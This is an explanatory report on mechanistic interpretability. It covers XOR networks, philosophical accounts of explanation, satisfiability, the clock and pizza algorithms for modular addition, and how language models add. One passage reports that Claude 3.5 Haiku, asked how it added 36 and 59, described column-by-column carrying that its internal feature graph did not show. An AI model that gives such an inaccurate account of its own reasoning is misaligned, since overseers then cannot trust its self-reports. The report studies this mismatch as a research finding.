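# What it means to explain why a trained neural network computes a given function

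## What it means to ask why a network computes a function

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and transforms it into another list, the output, through a series of steps called layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The values the units produce for a particular input are called activations. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have attention layers, which move information between positions in the input, such as the words of a sentence. For each position, an attention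 layer uses the activations to compute how much each position it can draw on should count, then takes a weighted average of the information at those positions.

A person chooses the network's layout, and training then sets the weights by adjusting them little by little to reduce the errors on a set of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* describes this approach as an advantage because the designer has to find only a suitable family of functions, not the exact function. The drawback is that the resulting function works but has no author who could explain how.

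Researchers sometimes train a network on a function they already know, such as adding two numbers or deciding whether a logical formula can be true. They can specify this function, called the target function, without mentioning the network. Such a network has little practical use, because an ordinary program would do the job better, but it lets researchers check explanations of the network against a known function.

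"Why does this network compute this function?" combines at least four questions: what procedure the weights carry out to get from inputs to outputs, why that procedure gives correct answers, why training arrived at it when other weights might have fitted the examples just as well, and why one particular input got the output it did. Answering one seldom answers another. A researcher could have a complete log of the training run and still not know the procedure, or know the procedure but not why it works. The cases that follow concern the procedure and its correctness. They cover single outputs only where logic gives the word "reason" an exact definition, and they leave out why training finds a particular procedure, which is a separate subject.

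### A proof that does not seem to explain

Given a network's weights, its output on any input follows necessarily by arithmetic. Writing down every multiplication and addition therefore always gives a complete answer to how the network got from input x to output y. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the straightforward explanation. They point out that it is a formal proof that the network outputs y on x, but typically not a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. If the number of possible inputs is finite, one can prove everything there is to prove about the network's outputs by brute force, repeating the calculation for every input. Most people who followed such a proof would feel that they knew *that* the network computes the function, but would still want to know why.

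A network small enough to take in at a glance shows what they might be missing. The function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two ReLU units are enough to compute it:

XOR(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1)

Brute force takes four lines.

| x | y | ReLU(x + y) | 2·ReLU(x + y − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
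| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The table proves the result. The reason it holds is that the formula depends only on how many inputs are 1, and it maps counts of 0, 1 and 2 to outputs of 0, 1 and 0, respectively.

The second term is needed because no linear formula computes XOR. As Ma (2025) illustrates in *Deep Learning Book 6.1*, the two inputs that should give 1 sit at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two corners. Algebraically, a formula ax + by + c that is right on the first three rows must have c = 0 and a = b = 1, so it gives 2 on the last row, where the answer should be 0. The second ReLU unit is zero on the first three rows and active on the last, where its term subtracts the surplus 2. This explanation also lets us predict something we couldn't predict from the four rows of the table alone, which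 is that changing the factor 2 to 1 would make the last row give 1, and the network would compute ordinary "or".

With four rows, a sceptic could fairly reply that the table is about as short as the reason and a good deal harder to get wrong. The reply weakens as the number of inputs grows. Each new binary input doubles the number of rows, so a function of n inputs has a table of 2^n rows, which for 30 inputs is more than a billion. The formula, on the other hand, extends easily. Write s for the number of inputs that are 1; then

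ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − …

with n terms in all gives 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even, because each further unit reverses the slope and the output zigzags between 0 and 1. For 30 inputs that leaves 31 values of s to consider instead of a billion rows, and the remark about slopes covers every n at once.

### What a known target adds

The reason just given for the XOR network has two parts. The first is that the network carries out a program h, which counts the ones in the input and returns 1 if the count is odd. The second is that h computes XOR. Only the first part depends on the network's weights. The second is a mathematical fact that someone could check without seeing the network.

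A known target function makes this split possible. When the target is XOR, addition, or satisfiability, we can ask whether h equals the target separately from asking what this particular network does, and an explanation can fail only on those two questions. When a network sorts photographs by whether they contain cats, nobody can independently write down the right answer for every array of pixels, so there is no target for h to equal, and the best we can do is compare outputs with human labels.

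Saying that the network "carries out h" can mean only that network and program give the same outputs, or also that they go through the same steps. For example, the expression ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) also computes XOR on binary inputs, but it does so by measuring the distance between them. "It counts the ones" would match its outputs but misdescribe how it computes them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi speak of behavioural faithfulness where only the outputs agree, and of explanatory faithfulness to the extent that the intermediate values in the explanation match the network's activations layer by layer, on inputs from a given distribution. From here on, "faithfulness" alone means explanatory faithfulness. Researchers usually test it by changing or replacing an internal value and checking whether the output changes as h predicts.

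Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Trained weights are rarely as tidy as 1 and −2, so a human-readable program will match them only approximately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at some chosen scale of precision. The precision needed depends on the explanation's purpose. Steering a network roughly requires less than giving a guarantee about it.

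### What philosophers count as an explanation

On one view, the straightforward explanation is a legitimate one. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) applies four familiar accounts of scientific explanation to an 18-layer network that classifies mammograms by breast density. On the deductive-nomological account, an explanation deduces the fact from laws and particular circumstances. For this network, one lists every weight and input value, adds the rule that an image goes to the most probable class, and deduces the classification. On the inductive-statistical account, an explanation makes the fact probable, so it would cite the training procedure and training images as grounds for expecting a certain accuracy. On the causal-mechanical account, an explanation describes the processes and interactions that lead to the output, so it follows signals from node to node.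 On the new mechanist account, an explanation describes, without gaps, the entities and activities that regularly produce the phenomenon. Here those are the nodes and layers and the signals they pass, from the arrival of the image to the final classification.

Erasmus and colleagues argue that all four accounts apply however large the network gets, since a deduction with a million premises is still a deduction. Complexity can prevent understanding, which depends on the person as well as on the explanation. They use "interpretation" only for turning one explanation into another that people understand better. They concede that their view commits them to accepting many bad or dissatisfying explanations as explanations.

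That seems a reasonable way to use the words, but it leaves open what makes the one-line reason for XOR better than the table. The four sketches also answer different questions. The statistical one is about training, and the other three describe how the network reaches its output. None explains why the procedure is correct, which is expected for a network without a mathematically specified target.

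Correctness needs an account of how mathematical facts explain one another, which is hard to give because explanations normally tell people something they did not know, about a matter that could have been otherwise. Mathematical truths could not have been otherwise, and in the standard formal models of knowledge everyone already knows them all. *Mathematical Explanations* (Halpern, 2024) considers why 4373 is the sum of two squares. One answer is the calculation 4373 = 62² + 23². Another is that 4373 is a prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, and by a theorem of Fermat's every such prime is a sum of two squares.

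Halpern solves this by letting the person who asks consider impossible situations, including some in which 4373 is not prime. A set of facts then explains a result if it meets three conditions. First, making the facts true would make the result true in every situation the asker considers possible. Second, wherever the facts and the result both hold, at least one of the facts is part of a cause of the result. Third, no smaller set of facts would meet the first two conditions. The answer from Fermat's theorem meets all three. The calculation fails the second, because in some situations 4373 is a prime of the right kind and would have been a sum of two squares even if 62² + 23² had equalled something else. Halpern therefore counts the calculation as a partial explanation at most.

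This applies only to someone who knows Fermat's theorem. For anyone else, the calculation may be the best answer available. The XOR example is a close parallel, though Halpern does not discuss neural networks. The four-row table resembles the calculation, and the remark about counting ones resembles the theorem. The impossible situations also fit fairly well the case of a researcher who has all the weights, and so in principle everything that follows from them, but does not know what function they compute.

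For the other half of the explanation, the claim that the network carries out h, the most explicit standard comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the procedures inside trained networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as the study of explanations with four properties:

- Model-level: the explanation concerns the network itself, and not the larger system of prompts and tools around it.
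- Ontic: it refers to things that are really there in the network, as opposed to convenient fictions.
- Causal-mechanistic: it goes step by step from input to output and leaves no gaps.
- Falsifiable: evidence could show it to be wrong.

The definition sets the scope of a field but does not rank the explanations within it. A full trace of the arithmetic seems to have all four properties, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that what makes one mechanistic explanation good remains an open problem. Part of their answer is that a good explanation compresses the behaviour it accounts for into something much shorter. Shortness alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. They also state a conjecture on which the field depends, that people can understand most of what matters in how such networks work. They offer no argument for it and leave others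 to prove or refute it.

### Satisfiability, easy and hard

Several of the networks discussed below learned to decide satisfiability, a target that people can specify in a few lines and that ranges from easy to apparently intractable. The ingredients are variables that can be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as *a* or *not a*. A clause joins literals with "or", and a formula in conjunctive normal form joins clauses with "and". Such a formula amounts to a list of demands, each of which any one of its literals can meet. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables meets all the demands together. For example, the clauses

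(a or b), (a or not b), (not a or b)

are satisfiable, by making both variables true. With (not a or not b) as a fourth clause they are not, because each clause now excludes one of the four possible assignments.

When no clause has more than two literals, the problem is called 2-SAT, and algorithms can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length. They use the fact that a two-literal clause is equivalent to an if-then statement. For example, (not a or b) means that if *a* is true, so is *b*. One can follow chains of such statements. In the four-clause example, *a* leads to *b*, which leads to *not a*, and *not a* leads to *b*, which leads back to *a*. Neither value of *a* is possible, so the formula is unsatisfiable. If such chains don't rule out both values of any variable, a satisfying assignment exists. Researchers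 can therefore compare a network trained on 2-SAT with a known, efficient program.

3-SAT, which allows three literals per clause, is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists. If none exists, no efficient program computes 3-SAT exactly. An efficient network trained on 3-SAT would then make errors, so an explanation of it could not take the form "it carries out h, and h is always right" and would have to account for partial success.

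The two possible verdicts on a formula also differ in what certifies them. A satisfiable formula has a short certificate, a satisfying assignment, which anyone can check clause by clause. An unsatisfiable formula needs a refutation. *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* defines refutations through their checker, a polynomial-time algorithm that accepts some string as a refutation of a formula exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Going through all 2^n assignments always yields a refutation, but a very long one. Whether some other proof system always yields short ones is an open question. Krajíček (2019) recounts in *The Cook-Reckhow definition* that Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed this question to be equivalent to a central one in complexity theory, whether NP is closed under complement (whether, for every problem in NP, the "no" answers also have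 short certificates). The survey *Algebraic Proof Complexity* (2016) notes that a negative answer would also imply P ≠ NP, which suggests how hard it must be to prove.

Refutations can be very long. *The Science of Brute Force* describes a 200-terabyte proof that satisfiability software constructed automatically. It shows that however one colours the positive integers with two colours, some three of them with a² + b² = c² have the same colour. Heule and Kullmann welcome such proofs, which they describe as "beyond human understanding". No person will ever read this one, but a computer can check every step.

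Whether that proof explains anything depends on what we want from an explanation, and the same is true for networks. In each case, it helps to ask which fact needs explaining, what kind of object counts as the explanation, and who or what checks it. For the 200-terabyte proof, the fact is that a colouring does not exist, the object is a refutation, and a program checks it. For the XOR network, the fact is that two ReLU units give the right answer on four inputs, the object is either a table or a sentence about counting, and anyone who can add can check it.

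## Modular addition: an algorithm people can read from the weights

Addition modulo n means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by n. Modulo 12, 10 + 5 is 3, as on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113 and worked out a procedure from the weights of one of them. The procedure is short enough to carry out by hand, and it has become a standard example of reading a network as a program.

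The network takes the sequence "a b =" as input, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112. It looks up each number's embedding, a trained list of 128 values. A single attention layer with four heads (sets of attention weights that operate side by side) follows, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer of 512 ReLU units. The network outputs 113 scores, called logits, one for each candidate answer c. The candidate with the highest score is the network's answer.

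There are 113² = 12,769 possible questions, and training used 30% of them. The network soon answered all of those correctly but failed on the rest. It answered the unseen questions almost perfectly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking, and Nanda and colleagues set out to explain it. It matters for understanding how the finished network adds mainly because a stored list of the training answers could not have produced it.

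### The algorithm

Imagine the numbers 0 to 112 on a circle, where each step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a full turn. The whole number k is the frequency, and the angle of one step is w = 2πk/113. The embedding of a contains the coordinates of its point on this circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the embedding of b does the same for b. The attention and MLP layers then combine them into the coordinates of the point for a + b, following two identities from school trigonometry:

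cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, each candidate c gets the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) do not depend on the input, so the network can store them as weights, and this last step needs only multiplication by constants and addition.

With modulus 5, frequency 1, a = 2 and b = 4, one step is 72°, so a is at 144° and b is at 288°. Their coordinates are (−0.809, 0.588) and (0.309, −0.951). The first identity gives (−0.809)(0.309) − (0.588)(−0.951) = 0.309, and the second gives (0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.951. These are the coordinates of the point at 72°, which represents the number 1. The five candidates score as follows.

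| c | Angle between a + b and c | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72° | 0.309 |
| 1 | 0° | 1 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.309 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.809 |
| 4 | 144° | −0.809 |

The highest-scoring answer is 1, which is correct because 2 + 4 = 6 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. The program also computes addition modulo 113 correctly for every input. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at a whole number of turns, and because 113 is prime, k(a + b − c)/113 is a whole number only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113. Experiments are needed to determine whether this network carries out the program.

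### Why one frequency is not enough

In the example, the right answer leads by 0.69. Modulo 113, the points lie much closer together and the best wrong candidate scores cos(2π/113), so the lead shrinks to about 0.0015. Changing the frequency does not widen the lead, because it only changes which wrong answer comes second. At frequency 14, the runner-up is the candidate 8 away from the right one, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full turn. Small errors in the network's arithmetic could easily reverse such a narrow lead.

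The network gets round this by adding up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, while a wrong answer that does well at one usually does badly at another. The candidate 8 away scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. The candidate 16 away does well at both (0.994 and 0.961), but frequency 52 gives it −0.65. If all frequencies count equally, the lead grows like this:

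| Frequencies | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 2 | 1.955 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 3 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| All five | 5 | 2.59 | 2.41 |

These five frequencies are not special. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved a bound on the right answer's lead over the wrong ones when the frequencies are random. For modulus 113, the bound implies that four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of putting the right answer more than 0.4 ahead of every wrong one. The number of frequencies needed for a given relative lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

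### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the network using a Fourier transform, which splits any list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. A list of 113 values could need 56 frequencies, but the embeddings had substantial weight at only six, five of which the later parts of the network also used. Attention weights and MLP activations rose and fell with the inputs at the same frequencies. This made the algorithm plausible, but a network could contain these waves and use them for a different computation.

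They then checked the steps. According to the algorithm, the weights leading from the MLP units to the 113 scores should store cos(wc) and sin(wc) for each key frequency, ten patterns in all. These patterns reproduced the weights with an error of under 0.55%. The activations feeding into each pattern should amount to cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), and that single term accounted for 93% to 98% of their variance across inputs. A sum of five cosines with fitted sizes accounted for 95% of the variance in the final scores, more than 1.4 million numbers over all inputs and candidates. For 433 of the 512 MLP units, sines, cosines and their products at one frequency explained at least 85% of the variance.

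The identities require multiplication. Attention can multiply because it averages its inputs using weights that also depend on those inputs. In this network, each head's weight on a was close to one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. Two heads formed products at frequencies 35 and 52 this way. The other two had opposite patterns that cancelled out, so they only made the embeddings larger. The MLP layer therefore seems to compute the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

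The last group of tests changed the network and measured its loss, which is lower the more probability the network gives to right answers. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7, and the trained network's loss was 0.00000024. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten patterns from the MLP activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

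That last result is the strongest evidence, since it shows that the network has no other way to reach the answer. The improvements are weaker evidence than they seem, because the loss is already so small that the network is right almost everywhere, and a 70% change makes no visible difference to its answers. The change also means that the cleaned-up version is not quite the original network. Nanda and colleagues interpret the discarded part as noise, which fits the results, but the algorithm does not explain that part.

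Four more networks with different random starting weights each used three or four frequencies, mostly different ones, and passed the same tests. Nanda and colleagues also used the account to study training, by measuring how well the network did with only the key frequencies and how badly it did without them. Both measures changed steadily for thousands of passes while performance on unseen questions stayed flat, so the algorithm was forming long before the answers to those questions improved. The researchers' companion website, *grokking paper*, provides the training code so others can repeat the exercise.

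The account probably persuaded people because the trigonometry is easy to follow, the predictions cover weights as well as outputs, and removing the proposed mechanism destroys the network's ability to do modular addition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, still presents trigonometric identities as the algorithm researchers recovered from networks trained on this task.

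### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether similar networks always learn the same algorithm. They called the algorithm described above the "clock". They trained networks to add modulo 59, and in some of them fixed the attention weights so that a and b always counted equally. These networks could not use attention to multiply, but they still learned to add perfectly, and their embeddings still formed circles.

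They proposed that this network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between the points for a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second factor depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. Modulo 5, the pairs (3, 3), (2, 4) and (0, 1) all have sum 1. Their midpoints lie at angles of 216°, 216° and 36°, which are opposite directions along the same line. Doubling the angle gives 72° in every case, the position of the number 1. The lines for different sums cut the disc into slices, hence the name "pizza". A network can use absolute values to double the angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. It can compute each absolute value with two ReLU units, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

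The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The factor is 1 for (3, 3) and 0.309 for (2, 4). A clock would give the correct answer the same lead for both pairs, but a pizza gives it a lead of 0.69 for (3, 3) and only 0.21 for (2, 4). When two points lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint falls near the centre and the lead almost vanishes.

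Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. They compared all the network's scores with both formulas. For each of the constant-attention network's three main circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance and the clock formula for about 75%. They also reduced the embeddings to a single circle. The constant-attention network then got 32.8% of questions right and failed completely at particular values of a − b, while a standard network showed no such dependence on a − b.

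Another test made the same small change to the embedding of a and to that of b, and compared the effects. The effects must be the same if the network uses only the average of the two embeddings, but they generally differ if it multiplies them. On a measure where 100% means identical effects, the constant-attention network scored 99.4% and the standard one 33.4%.

Both networks got every answer right, so no one could tell from the outputs alone which algorithm each used. The two formulas for XOR, one counting the ones and the other measuring a distance, posed the same problem. Changing how much the networks' attention weights could depend on the input changed whether they learned the clock or the pizza algorithm, and wider networks were more likely to learn the pizza. One very wide network with normal attention also met the criteria for a pizza, and some networks may combine both algorithms.

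A larger gap is that some networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy in these experiments had embeddings that passed the test for circles. Others had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. Their test was strict, so some of the rejected networks may have had imperfect circles. Still, finding an algorithm in one network, or in five, is weak evidence of how common it is.

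### What the MLP layer does

Zhong and colleagues ran the pizza's MLP layer on every input to show that it doubles the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) objected in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this brute-force method leaves the layer a black box. The original account of the clock had the same gap, since it identified what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how the ReLU units compute the output from the input.

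Yip and colleagues studied networks with constant attention, again modulo 59. They found that nearly every unit works at one main frequency, and that each unit has a position on the circle, its phase φ, at which it responds most strongly. The phase in the unit's outgoing weights is almost exactly twice the phase in its incoming weights. Leaving aside the pizza's factor for the distance between a and b, a unit with phase φ therefore contributes a term of the form

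ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ)

to the score of candidate c. The phases of the units spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding the terms up, each with a suitable weight, resembles a standard way of computing an area under a curve: divide it into narrow rectangles and add those. Each unit supplies one rectangle, and its weights set the width. With infinitely many units, the sum would become an integral over all phases from −π to π, whose exact value is

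⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c))

We can see why without doing the whole calculation. Changing the inputs only shifts the first wave around the circle, and the integral covers the whole circle. If we write θ for w(a + b)/2 + φ, the second factor becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)). Expanding this and integrating leaves cos(w(a + b − c)) times a constant, because the other term's positive values on one side of the circle cancel its negative values on the other. The constant is the integral of ReLU(cos θ)·cos 2θ, which is ⅔. This argument covers all inputs, just as the remark about counting ones covered every row of the XOR table.

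A real layer has finitely many units, so it approximates the integral with some error. In the main network, this error was between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues also proved upper limits on the error from the weights alone, without checking each input. These limits were between 48% and 70%, far above the true error but low enough to give a meaningful guarantee for every input. The gap suggests that the integral is right but that they do not fully understand how the rectangles compensate for one another, as they acknowledge. Judging an explanation by what it lets one prove with little computation is a different standard from readability, and one that Yip and colleagues had earlier helped to develop on networks that find the largest of several numbers.

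In a larger sample of 151 networks, the pattern held well but not everywhere. In 100 of them, every unit examined had the same main frequency going in and coming out. Within those 100, the error was below 10% for 82% of the combinations of network and frequency.

The clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the main network's final scores and the pizza formula only 86%, even though the network could not do the multiplication in attention that the clock algorithm needs. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second wave in each unit, usually at twice the main frequency. This wave adds to the right answer's lead when a and b are almost opposite, which is where the pizza algorithm is weak. The network therefore uses the pizza algorithm but produces scores close to the clock's, so someone who looked only at the scores would have identified the wrong algorithm.

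### One algorithm or several?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. They model this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders after division by smaller numbers. For example, if a number below 15 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 2 when divided by 5, it must be 7. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and only 7 is in both sets.

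A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use. McCracken and colleagues propose that units pick out approximate sets instead. A unit at a given frequency is active when the answer falls in one stretch of that frequency's circle. Answers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another, so combining several frequencies gives one candidate a higher score than the rest. They report that this description fits transformers and plain multilayer networks with one to four layers, for both prime and composite moduli.

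The template unifies these networks partly by leaving out details. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, which a programmer can write with different data structures, and they allow that quite different circuits may implement it. That may be the right level of description for someone who wants to know how networks in general add, but it doesn't show whether a given network multiplies, as in the clock algorithm, or averages, as in the pizza algorithm.

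Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, occurs in practice. They grouped all MLP units of one frequency and examined the values entering them, before the ReLU. If attention had computed the sum of the angles, all input pairs with the same sum would land on the same point of a circle. In the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a clock and a pizza, the values instead formed almost the same filled disc, which is the pattern averaging produces, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance.

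They also prove that the clock cannot occur if each unit receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no products. That premise comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the argument depends on the measurements showing that most units fit this description. Those measurements seriously challenge the usual account of attention, but they do not eliminate the difference Zhong and colleagues measured in how standard and constant-attention networks respond to changes in their embeddings. The disc also does not rule out the trigonometric identities as a description of the whole network, since the MLP layer could still form the products. The dispute is about where the network forms them and what counts as the same algorithm, and neither paper settles it.

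### How much evidence is enough

Checking all 12,769 questions could establish that the original network adds correctly. The algorithm offers a reason that people can follow, but people also have to judge whether the measurements support it, and nobody fixed in advance how good those measurements had to be. Nanda and colleagues set the threshold for a well-explained unit at 85% of variance and left the remaining 79 units unchanged when they tested the replacements. They concluded that every network that had trained with weight decay (a steady pressure towards small weights) and answered unseen questions correctly used some variation of the algorithm, although in one of those networks the sum of cosines accounted for only 64% of the variance in the scores.

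A threshold alone would not have prevented the later disputes. The clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the scores of a network that averages, and researchers disagreed about the steps behind the original network's outputs even though trigonometric descriptions of those outputs remained accurate.

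## Addition in language models: explanations judged by human readers

The networks in the previous section trained only on modular addition. A language model trains on text to predict the next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a number, and learns ordinary addition in the process. Anyone can check its sums, but the model is far larger than a one-layer transformer and does many things besides add. Three well-known published accounts of how such models add look quite different from one another.

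The models in the first two accounts read a number such as 226 as a single token, so their input isn't separated into the digits that the school method of adding column by column relies on.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, which have between 6 and 70 billion weights. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find the parts that matter, they replaced one component's activations with those from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the model's answer shifted towards the other prompt's answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, and the MLP layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues kept only this circuit and held everything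 else at its average value, it accounted for 96% of the model's performance. They call this figure faithfulness, but because it measures outputs, it is what this report earlier called behavioural faithfulness.

They then looked at individual neurons, the units of the MLP layers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for accurate answers, and many of them responded to simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. On "226 − 68 =", several such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest.

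Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules overlap and work in no particular order. They drew up the list of rule types by looking at activation patterns. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that most activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts the rule covers. By that test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator followed at least one rule.

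Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts covered by that type's rule by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their rules applied to the prompt, brought accuracy close to zero. On average, more rules applied to the prompts Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, so a shortage of rules does not explain its mistakes. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on the prompts it got wrong.

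### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. In each model, the activations for a number closely fit what Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalized helix. The helix consists of a straight line, with larger numbers further along it, and four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A number's position on the period-10 circle gives its last digit, and its position on the period-2 circle shows whether it is odd.

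They propose that the models add with the clock algorithm from the previous section, turning each circle by the right amount. The positions for 36 + 59 are as follows.

| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The last row alone would determine the answer if the arithmetic were exact. But neighbouring numbers lie very close together on a circle of 100, as they did modulo 113, so the smaller circles help to distinguish 95 from 94 and 96.

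To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number. They replaced the activations for that number with values computed from the helix formula for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. It rose by 7.21 with the helix formula, 8.34 with the model's own activations for the right number, 6.13 with a standard statistical compression to the same number of dimensions, and 3.09 with a polynomial that had as many terms as the helix formula. The helix did worse than the statistical compression on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it probably isn't the only structure the model uses for numbers.

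They also traced the stages of the calculation in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They suspect that the model combines the two helices using trigonometric identities, but they acknowledge that they could not isolate that step. This is a serious gap, because the combining step is what distinguishes the clock from the pizza. There is good evidence that GPT-J encodes both the inputs and the sum as helices, but much weaker evidence that it gets from one to the other by rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock may be one of several methods.

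### Two paths to 95

The third account concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a substitute for its MLP layers out of 30 million "features", artificial units that are active on few inputs and are often easier to label than neurons. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others, removed the minor features, and grouped the rest by hand. They then changed groups of features in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected from the graph.

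For 36 + 59, the graph contains two paths that run in parallel:

- The rough path starts from a feature for adding something near 57. This leads to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92.
- The exact path starts from a feature for a second number ending in 9. This leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and then to one for a sum ending in 5.

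Neither path gives the answer alone. But if the rough estimate of 92 is off by less than 5, the sum lies between 88 and 96, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. The exact path amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums. Many people also use such a table, but they don't usually combine it with an estimate.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text that contains no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the correct year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped this feature for the one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The swap is better evidence than the graph because it altered the original model and produced the error we would expect from the label.

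Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for this longer exchange contained the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training text, while learning to add through a separate process.

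Lindsey and colleagues caution that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from those successes. They also say that simplifying the diagrams involved subjective choices.

### Do the accounts conflict?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) treats the helix as evidence that language models run an algorithm and the bag of heuristics as evidence for the opposing view. The helix and heuristics studies both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the difference can't be due to the choice of models.

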